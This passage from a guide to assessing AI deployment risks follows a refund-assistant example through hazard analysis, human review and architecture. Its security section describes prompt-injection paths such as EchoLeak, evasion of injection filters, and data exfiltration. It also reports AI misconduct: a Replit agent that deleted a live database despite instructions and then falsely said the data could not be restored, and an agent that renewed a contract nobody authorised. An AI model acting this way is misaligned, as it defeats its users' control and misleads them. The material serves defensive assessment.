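In the last step, the assessor asks why each unsafe action might happen and why a correct instruction might not take effect. For example, a payment might go out before the warehouse has opened the parcel. The order record may change to "returned" as soon as the courier scans the box, so the model and the clerk both treat the goods as having arrived in good order. The warehouse may find the box empty but have no quick way to tell the clerks. The refund policy may not require anyone to wait for an inspection. Or the clerk may put the refund on hold, but the payment tool may still send it during an overnight run of unfinished payments.

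A more accurate model would not prevent any of these. The remedies are a separate "inspected" entry in the order record, a message from the warehouse, a sentence in the policy and a correction to the payment tool. The assessor records each remedy as a requirement and links it to the unsafe action, hazard and loss it is meant to prevent, so that a manager who wants to drop the requirement can see why it is there.

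### Does the method work for AI?

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems. The first was a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a system that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes using reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error. The third was a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author did the analyses herself, after a meeting with the sepsis model's developers and eight months of monthly meetings with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom had developed algorithms for insulin injection. Her analysis of the image generators followed eight interviews and a 15-person workshop.

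They found that the four steps carried over, with changes. The list of losses had to include privacy, creativity and professional reputation as well as death and damage. The unsafe actions needed little adaptation, though whether an action was unsafe often depended more on the social setting than on technical timing. The scenarios needed a new class, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the system can do faster than anyone changes the safeguards. In the sepsis case, they identified a misdiagnosis that an audit of the model alone could have missed, because it arises when a clinician misreads or overtrusts an imperfect alert.

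The study is good evidence that a trained analyst can use STPA on AI, but weaker evidence that a busy company would. Practitioners supplied information but did not carry out the analyses, and the researchers piloted the resulting guideline with graduate students and in workshops. None of the three systems was an agent. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and choices, and recommend that several people do the analysis and compare their lists. The study did not measure whether any of the systems became safer.

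Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply the steps to a small agent that reschedules conflicting meetings and emails the people affected. In their example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent reveals the reason to his colleagues while moving a work meeting, with no attacker involved. The analysis derives one requirement from the user's privacy, that emails leave out private details unless he agrees, and another from his colleagues' wish for prompt news, that the agent send an email about every change. Both are needed because an agent that sent no emails would meet the privacy requirement without doing its job.

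Doshi and colleagues then sort the agent's actions into those it must never take, those it must take, those it may take freely and those a user must confirm. An automatic checker, run on a mathematical model of the agent, found leaks without these rules and none with them. They have not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

Developers have also started to use language models for hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and finds hazards in it, including a report being emailed with unresolved errors. An assessor who gets her table from a language model should therefore treat the table as a draft.

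### The conditions under which the system is supposed to work

A list of hazards describes what must not happen, but not the conditions in which the system is designed to work properly. Engineers of self-driving cars describe these conditions in an operational design domain. A car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather and dangerous on a city street in snow, so calling it "safe" means little without specifying the road and the weather.

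Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that other AI systems need the same kind of description. In her view, most auditors of algorithms test general properties without specifying where the system will operate. The risk of a general-purpose model can't be assessed this way, because the model has too many uses, each with its own harms. She concludes that such a model needs a separate assessment for each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general.

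Khlaaf's proposed domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the attack surface, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. The assessor looks for hazards in each combination. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training images include too few people with darker skin, which makes it more likely to miss their cancers.

The categories are useful prompts, but they mostly describe who and what a failure could affect, so the assessor still has to add checkable limits. For the refund assistant, these might be emails in English, orders from the retailer's own website in the past 12 months, claims of up to $200, and no more than 600 requests a day (all assumptions). Ordinary software can check these limits and send any request outside them to a clerk without a draft.

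Other limits are much harder to enforce. A self-driving car can use a map to check whether it is on a motorway, but no simple test shows whether a customer's story resembles those in the training examples. The domain must also include fraudsters, because the retailer can't exclude them with an instruction, as a carmaker can exclude snowstorms by telling owners not to drive in them.

### The Epic sepsis model

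A case from American hospitals shows what can happen when a model is used in conditions other than its developer's. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that estimated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This figure is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

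Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It caught only 183 cases in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. There were therefore about 38 stays with alerts for each case in which the alert could have improved care. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

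The health news site STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) returned to the Michigan data and counted only the predictions made before clinicians had recognised the illness. On those predictions, the older model did about as well as chance. Part of its apparent skill had probably come from signs that a doctor was already worried, such as a test order. In STPA's terms, the alert was mistimed. Neither study shows how well the revised model works, but both show why a hospital should ask when a prediction arrives as well as how accurate it is.

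A tool's position in the workflow matters in other kinds of screening too. In *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024), the research director of a medical device company describes software that screens images for disease. Scotland had a single service with few staff, but in England an image could pass through a chain of increasingly expensive readers. The system detected a different share of the sick and cleared a different share of the healthy depending on where the software was placed in the workflow. This is one man's recollection, without figures, but the effect is plausible because software that screens every image has an easier mix of cases than software that screens only those a human reader found doubtful.

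### What sets the size of the harm

Khlaaf leaves the likelihood of a hazard outside her framework, because nobody has good ways to estimate it for AI models. The size of the harm is easier to estimate, since it depends largely on four features of the workflow: the system's authority (what it can do without anyone's consent), whether people can reverse its actions, how many actions it takes, and how fast. For repeated payments, a rough formula is

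loss = payments per hour × amount of each × hours until somebody stops them × share of the money that nobody recovers.

The formula does not include the model's quality. Suppose a fraudster finds a wording that makes the refund assistant accept any claim, and sends 100 claims an hour from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. Each claim is for the maximum amount, and the retailer recovers nothing. If the assistant can issue payments, all 1,000 go out overnight. If it can only draft them, the claims wait for the clerks, who we assume approve 50 before one of them notices the pattern. The table compares the losses at the current limit of $200 with those at a limit of $5,000.

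| What the assistant may do | $200 limit | $5,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft refunds for a clerk to approve | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Pay refunds itself | $200,000 | $5,000,000 |

All four cases use the same model, with the same weakness. The worst outcome costs 500 times as much as the mildest because of two decisions that involve no machine learning. Even the mildest costs more than three times the $3,000 a month that the retailer was willing to lose.

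Raising the limit, by contrast, would add little to the losses from accidental errors. If 1% of the 10,000 monthly requests led to a wrong payment and the average refund was $60, the retailer would lose $6,000 a month under either limit, as long as it kept selling the same goods. A higher limit mainly helps people who choose how much to claim, so an assessor who multiplied the error rate by the average refund would wrongly conclude that raising the limit would barely increase losses.

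The retailer can also change the other terms of the formula. It pays out about $20,000 on an ordinary day, so a daily cap of $30,000 would leave some room for busier days and would keep the overnight loss to $30,000 at either limit. But once the fraudster had used up the cap, honest customers would have to wait too, which makes H2 more likely. A two-day delay between decision and payment would give somebody time to cancel most of the false refunds, and it is short compared with the 14-day deadline. In both cases the assessor has to go back to the table of unsafe actions, because a control that prevents wrong payments can also delay correct ones.

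An incident in July 2025 involved the same features. Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing without permission. It nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

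Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent produced the explanation that it had "panicked". An assessor should give this little weight, because a language model can generate a plausible reason for an action even when that reason didn't cause it.

The agent had the authority to delete live data, and the instruction not to was only text for the model to read. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Both measures reduce what the agent can destroy, however often it makes mistakes. A user who had believed the false statement about the backup would have lost the data for good. If the retailer is counting on its bank to recall a wrong payment, somebody should test this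 by sending a small payment and trying to get it back.

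## Assessing human interaction: whether people will catch the system's errors

The example in the last section assumed that the clerks would stop all but 50 of the 1,000 false claims the fraudster sent overnight. Many real systems depend on a similar assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. Relying on human approval assumes that people will behave in a certain way, and an assessor can measure whether they do.

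The assessor needs both the catch rate, which is the share of bad drafts that the reviewers stop, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of good drafts that they stop by mistake. The catch rate isn't enough on its own because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect one. Both rates depend on the screen, the workload and the mix of cases, so a rate measured in one office is weak evidence about another.

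### Agreeing with a wrong draft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a clerk approves a false draft. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a clerk overlooks a stolen account because the draft doesn't mention it.

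*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

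Correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures, so the gap doesn't show how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with unaided reading. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, included an unaided baseline, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified an object before seeing the AI's advice. Members of the public then switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. The task and the people differed from those in the mammogram study, so the order of the steps may not explain the difference, but the retailer could easily test whether it matters. The experiment measured only errors of commission.

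### Errors that almost never appear

If 10 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly emails contain hidden instructions and the model follows them 5% of the time, it would write about one bad draft every two months, or one in 20,000. If four clerks share the work equally, each would see one about every eight months.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

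Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity, written d′) from how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target (the criterion, c). In the simplest version of the theory, with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

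catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c) and false rejection rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

Caruso and colleagues found that rarity raised the criterion substantially and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Suppose a clerk has a sensitivity (d′) of 2. With a neutral criterion of 0, she catches 84% of bad drafts and wrongly rejects 16% of good ones. If her criterion rises to 0.75, she catches 60% and wrongly rejects 4%. She can still tell good drafts from bad as well as before, but she needs more evidence before she rejects one. The shift is reasonable, because across 10,000 emails it spares about 1,200 honest customers a delay while missing a few more frauds. Telling her to "be more careful" asks her to reverse it, and the managers should know that this would delay many more honest customers to catch those few frauds.

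The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. It also has limits here. Small studies reported larger effects, which may reflect publication bias. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had rates between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, whereas the clerk's rate is 0.005%. The effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which clerks seldom do. The tasks were also visual searches, not comparisons of an email with an order record. *No stone unturned* is a little closer to office work, because its participants had to turn virtual cubes to inspect them. They also missed more targets when targets were rare, although they didn't spend less time searching.

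Adding a second clerk may help less than expected, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most reviewers make. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgments usually reduced misses, but it failed in a condition where 10% of cases were targets and individuals already missed more than half of them.

### What users approve

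Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from a long series of warnings or requests, nearly all of which turn out to need no action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes the same problem among users of its programming agent, Claude Code, and calls it "approval fatigue". By default, Claude Code asked permission before running commands or modifying files.

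Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since 97% of the commands may have been safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are capable of refusing. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with all permission checks switched off.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier trained to recognise harmful actions blocked 89% of the same commands.

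Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product that replaces most approval prompts with the classifier. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer protecting her own company's database might do better. The article also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands. Still, the result weakens the case for counting frequent approval prompts as a strong control.

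The testers also added little to the classifier. It missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those, or about 5%. An assessor who assumed that the testers would catch these at their usual rate of 13.6% would have expected them to stop about 16. Such dependence between controls changes the total risk.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted drafts

The retailer can measure its clerks' catch rate by planting bad drafts. Real attacks produce only one bad draft every two months, so collecting 92 of them would take more than 15 years. The assessor alters old claims so that the correct decision is to refuse, then adds drafts that wrongly approve them to the ordinary queue. The payment tool identifies the planted cases by a hidden number and never pays them. The clerks should know that such tests take place, but not when.

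The number of drafts depends on the precision she needs. For a catch rate near p and a margin of error e, at 95% confidence,

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e².

With p = 0.6 and e = 0.1, n is about 92. If the clerks catch 55 of 92, the assessor can report a catch rate of roughly 50% to 70%. This is precise enough to distinguish a useful control from a nearly worthless one, but the sample is too small to compare clerks, because with 23 drafts each the margin grows to about 20 points. The formula treats the drafts as independent, so if one clerk is much weaker than the others, the true margin for the office is wider.

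Planting bad drafts is likely to make the measured catch rate higher than the everyday one, because it makes bad drafts more common. Spread over a month, 92 planted drafts would be one in every 109 drafts, about 180 times as common as the real attacks. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in students who searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, the students found 68.0% of the rare targets in an ordinary session and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra trials with known targets. Planting 15 drafts a month for six months would reduce the distortion but not remove it.

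In another experiment, the students looked for two letters, but the extra trials contained only one of them, and the students got better at finding only that one. If all the planted drafts have an inflated amount, the assessor learns only how well clerks spot inflated amounts, and may train them to look for nothing else. She needs to plant several types of case, including emails with hidden instructions, and about 92 of any type for which she wants a separate estimate.

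A test can be worth keeping because it improves performance. Many countries require airports to project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, partly to monitor the screeners. The retailer could likewise keep planting a few drafts every month after the assessment ends.

### A test car in Tempe

Uber had the equipment to check whether the people supervising its self-driving cars were paying attention, but rarely used it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. This account follows the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

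| Seconds before impact | The driving software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not on the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
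| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Its software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not track her movement across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators trained for that situation.

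The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking after false alarms. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the design relied on the operator rather than having the software brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo's emergency braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

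The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and begin to respond, and gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

It also named Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to develop when an automated system seldom fails. The operator had completed that route 73 times in automated mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The company had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the preceding year.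 It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

Uber had removed or weakened several protections while relying on the operator's attention, and it never established how often operators were watching the road. An assessor who stopped at the probable cause would miss this and recommend a more disciplined operator. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and the Volvo's braking, abandoned the one-second delay, and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

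### Designing the review

The refund clerk's screen is the first thing to inspect. If it shows only the draft and the model's summary of the email, the clerk can only compare one model output with another, and an instruction in the email that corrupted the draft may have corrupted the summary too. Showing her the original email is better but not enough, because she can't see white text on a white background. The screen should display all the text the model received, in one legible colour, next to an order record straight from the database.

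*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows why separate evidence matters. On 122 difficult questions, seeing the model's top two answers made people more accurate where the model was right but gave no meaningful gain where it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, so an explanation from the model is not a reliable remedy. A reference the clerk can open and check is more useful than a fluent explanation.

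The time a reviewer has also matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, not people, on financial briefs with planted errors. The AI caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A clerk who has 20 seconds can make perhaps one comparison. But a longer minimum time doesn't guarantee that she will catch more errors, because she may spend it thinking about something else. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to such lapses, and Becker and colleagues note that a forced delay had failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect in earlier work. Shorter review sessions may help more than a longer minimum time.

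The clerk also needs the power to stop a payment, and stopping one should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a written explanation, the retailer is giving its clerks an incentive to agree with the system. The assessor should also ask how the retailer treated the last clerk who delayed the queue.

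Finally, some actions may not need approval. Suppose a thorough check takes five minutes and costs $2. If nobody checks the drafts, manipulated emails cost an average of one cent per draft ($200 divided by 20,000), and accidental errors cost about 60 cents, assuming, as in the last section, that 1% of requests lead to wrong payments averaging $60. Checking all 10,000 drafts thoroughly would therefore cost $20,000 a month to prevent losses of about $6,100. These averages leave out the fraudster who finds a wording that always works, but a daily cap on payments limits that loss more reliably than checks by a tired clerk.

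The retailer could reserve the thorough checks for large claims, new bank accounts and drafts that conflict with the order record. It shouldn't select cases only by the model's confidence, which may still be high when the model is following a hidden instruction.

### When human review is worth its cost

People catch errors that software misses when the conditions are right. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked court papers in debt cases where the defendant had not responded. An assistant that cited its evidence raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by more than 25%. The reviewers had specific requirements to check and documents to check them against. People can also use knowledge that isn't in any record, such as a clerk's memory of four strangely similar emails that morning, and they can answer for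 a decision to an angry customer.

The opposing evidence is also substantial. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made pretrial decisions with and without a risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. An ineffective review can be worse than none if managers use it to justify raising the refund ceiling or dropping another control, much as Uber relied on its operator.

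Both sets of results are credible because they describe different work. Human review tends to succeed when errors are fairly common, the evidence is independent, and reviewers have the time and authority to act on it. It tends to fail when reviewers see a long run of correct outputs and have little else to judge them by. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally, even though its classifier did far better than the testers.

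The managers' proposal to pay refunds under $50 without approval would give the clerks more time to check larger claims. If 6,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims are under $50 and the clerks now spend two minutes on each draft, they would have five minutes for each of the remaining 4,000. The change would also encourage fraudsters to claim $49, so the retailer would need a separate daily cap on unreviewed payments. The assessor should plant drafts with errors among the larger claims before and after a trial, to find out whether the clerks use the extra three minutes to read the emails.

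## Assessing the architecture: what the model can read, change and send out

The clerks will miss some manipulated drafts, so the assessor needs to know what an attacker gains from a missed draft. That depends mostly on the architecture, meaning the connections between the model and the data, tools and people around it. She can work out most of this from the drawing she made when she set the scope, without running the model.

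### Tracing what comes in and what can leave

The drawing already shows who can write to each component and where the trust boundaries run. The assessor now marks every source the model reads, every tool it can call, what each tool can change, and every route by which information can leave the system. Emails and payments are easy to find, but she may overlook a web search, which sends the search terms to another company, or a log that a supplier can read. Information can also leave through a screen that loads pictures from the internet, because the request for a picture can carry data.

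She then asks what would happen if the model did everything an attacker told it to do. This assumption is pessimistic, but with it she doesn't need to know how often the model resists. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a similar exercise, in which security teams trace the path from untrusted material to a serious effect and look for an independent boundary that limits it. A payment tool that rejects any amount above $200 is independent because it applies the limit whatever the model writes. A line in the system prompt that forbids the model to reveal addresses doesn't qualify, since the exercise assumes that the attacker controls the model that reads it.

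The guide also suggests identifying the worst outcome that an agent can cause before a person or another system has to make a decision. If an agent reads customer files and drafts messages, an approval step can stop a message from going out, but by then the agent has already read the files, and the data may leave by another route.

### The refund assistant under an attacker's control

We assume that each draft includes a reply, which the system emails to the customer once the clerk approves it. We also assume that the order lookup accepts any order number the model gives it, and that the clerk's screen displays drafts as web pages.

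| Connection | Who can influence it | What a fully obedient model could do | Boundary outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Anyone | Take instructions from it | None |
| Delivery notes in the order record | Couriers | Take instructions from them | None |
| Order lookup | The model, which chooses the order number | Read any customer's address and purchases | None |
| Draft decision | The model | Recommend a refund that the policy doesn't grant | The clerk and the $200 ceiling |
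| Reply to the customer | The model | Include another customer's address | The clerk, if she notices |
| Clerk's screen | The model, through the draft | Send data to an outside server when the draft opens | None |

The lookup is a more serious problem than the false refunds the managers were worried about. A false refund has to get past a clerk and costs at most $200. The lookup exposes every customer's record to a single hostile email, and the screen could send that data out before the clerk reads anything. The retailer had said it would tolerate no leaks of addresses.

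Both faults are easy to fix. Ordinary code can take the order number from the customer's request, fetch that one record and pass it to the model. The model then has no lookup tool and never receives anybody else's data. The system should send the reply to the address in the order record, because a fraudster can forge the sender's address on an email. The screen can show drafts as plain text.

The assessor should also ask whether the model handles one email at a time. If the retailer saves money by giving it 50 emails in a single session, one hostile email could cause the model to corrupt the drafts for the other 49 customers and copy their details into its reply to the attacker.

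### Why a better model doesn't solve the problem

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows an equally reliable way to do this with a language model.

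Developers can train a model to obey fewer hidden instructions, and tests can measure how often it still obeys them. But the retailer, not the developer, decided that strangers' emails, customers' records and outgoing replies would all pass through one model. The opinion piece *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) is right that excessive permissions remain when a company switches to a better model. Its claim that the model is rarely the weak point is too strong, since a model that resists more attacks makes harm less likely.

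Many companies put a filter in front of the model to catch hidden instructions. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure, because an attacker can keep trying until he finds one of the remaining 1%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program that rewrites an attack repeatedly, learning only whether each attempt worked. A filter called PIGuard had blocked every attack in a fixed set aimed at an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones, but the increase is a good reason to distrust any filter that its maker tested only on a fixed list.

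Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when users let the text an agent reads determine what it does, as in "do what this email asks". The refund assistant is less exposed to this because its task is the same for every email.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. The attacker needs untrusted content to give the agent instructions, private data to have something worth stealing, and outside communication to get the data out.

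Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but the choice often depends on the task. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that reviews code from strangers. That agent has to read untrusted content, so the operator has to hide the passwords or cut off the network instead. The refund assistant also has to read strangers' emails. Restricting it to one order record removes most of the private data, and displaying its output as plain text on the clerk's screen blocks one way of sending data out.

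Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule and extends it from theft to other harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

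An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's main example is an assistant for a personal inbox. A spam email could contain instructions for it to forward private messages. The designer could let the assistant read only emails from trusted senders (dropping A), run it in a test environment with no real data (dropping B), or have the user confirm messages to unfamiliar recipients (restricting C). An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

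The refund assistant has all three properties and depends on the clerk for supervision. If the managers let refunds under $50 go out without her approval, the assistant will break the rule unless something else validates each payment. The payment tool could check that the warehouse has marked the goods as inspected, that the refund is no more than the customer paid, and that the money will go back to the original card. Customers can't write to those records, so even an attacker with full control of the model could get little beyond what the retailer already owed him. The reply to the customer would also go out unread, so it should be fixed text.

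Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. This last limit is serious because human approval counts as a safeguard under the rule, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The rule also doesn't account for amounts, so an assistant that can pay $200 has the same three properties as one that can pay $5,000. The rule is a quick way to find designs that need more work, but the assessor still has to trace the paths and estimate the losses.

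### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have access to. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak internal data by sending an employee an email. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, without opening the email or clicking on anything. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

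*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how Copilot's safeguards failed. A classifier checked incoming text for hidden instructions but missed those in an email that read like ordinary business correspondence. Copilot then used this email alongside the company's own files. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The program that displayed the answers contacted outside addresses automatically, and its list of permitted addresses included a Microsoft service that could pass requests on to others.

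Each of these components was reasonable by itself. Searching emails makes an assistant useful, and people expect a program to display pictures. The harm required all of them together, so a test of the model alone could not have found the whole path. An assessor who had traced the routes by which data could leave the system would have reached the display program and asked which outside servers it could contact, and whether any of those could relay a request.

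Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in real use. They describe a demonstration by researchers, which is evidence that such a path existed but not that anyone suffered a loss.

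A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users had connected it to their Gmail accounts. An attack would have sent the data out from the provider's servers, so the user's employer might have seen nothing in its own network records. A customer of a hosted assistant should therefore ask the provider what it logs and which outside addresses the service can reach.

Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal documents, for example by putting labels around it and telling the model never to follow instructions between them. Labels may help, but unlike limits on what the model can reach, they work only if the model complies.

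### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. A tool for answering questions about orders should have a password that lets it read the order database but not change it. OpenAI advises issuing credentials that expire quickly and work for only one task, and keeping them out of the text the model reads. It also advises placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. The refund ceiling therefore belongs in the payment tool. If it were in the program that passes the model's messages to the tool, an attacker who found another way to reach the tool would bypass it.

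The assessor also has to consider permissions in combination. Reading customer records and sending emails may each be acceptable alone, but a model that can do both could leak the records. An update may also give write access to a connection with another company's service, even if that connection was read-only when the retailer approved it. The retailer should block new functions until somebody has reviewed them.

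Even narrow permissions can't confine an agent to the purpose of its task. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount are both within its permissions, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. The refund assistant could have the same problem if the retailer let it offer vouchers to unhappy customers. A ceiling would limit the cost of each voucher, but wouldn't ensure that a voucher was an appropriate response to the complaint. Decisions like these need separate approval.

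### Isolated execution

Some agents write and run programs, so a list of permitted tools doesn't capture everything they can do. Their operators can run them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can open and which network addresses it can contact. The UT Austin slides show how the two limits support each other. If a coding agent receives a hostile instruction to send a secret key to a stranger, the limit on files stops it from reading the key, and the limit on the network stops it from sending anything to an unapproved address.

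Buying an agent product doesn't guarantee limits on what the model can read, change and send out. OpenAI warns that an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools, may provide no isolation, so the assessor needs to find out what does provide it.

AI companies have made this mistake themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident. The test environment had a network route to outside computers that should not have existed.

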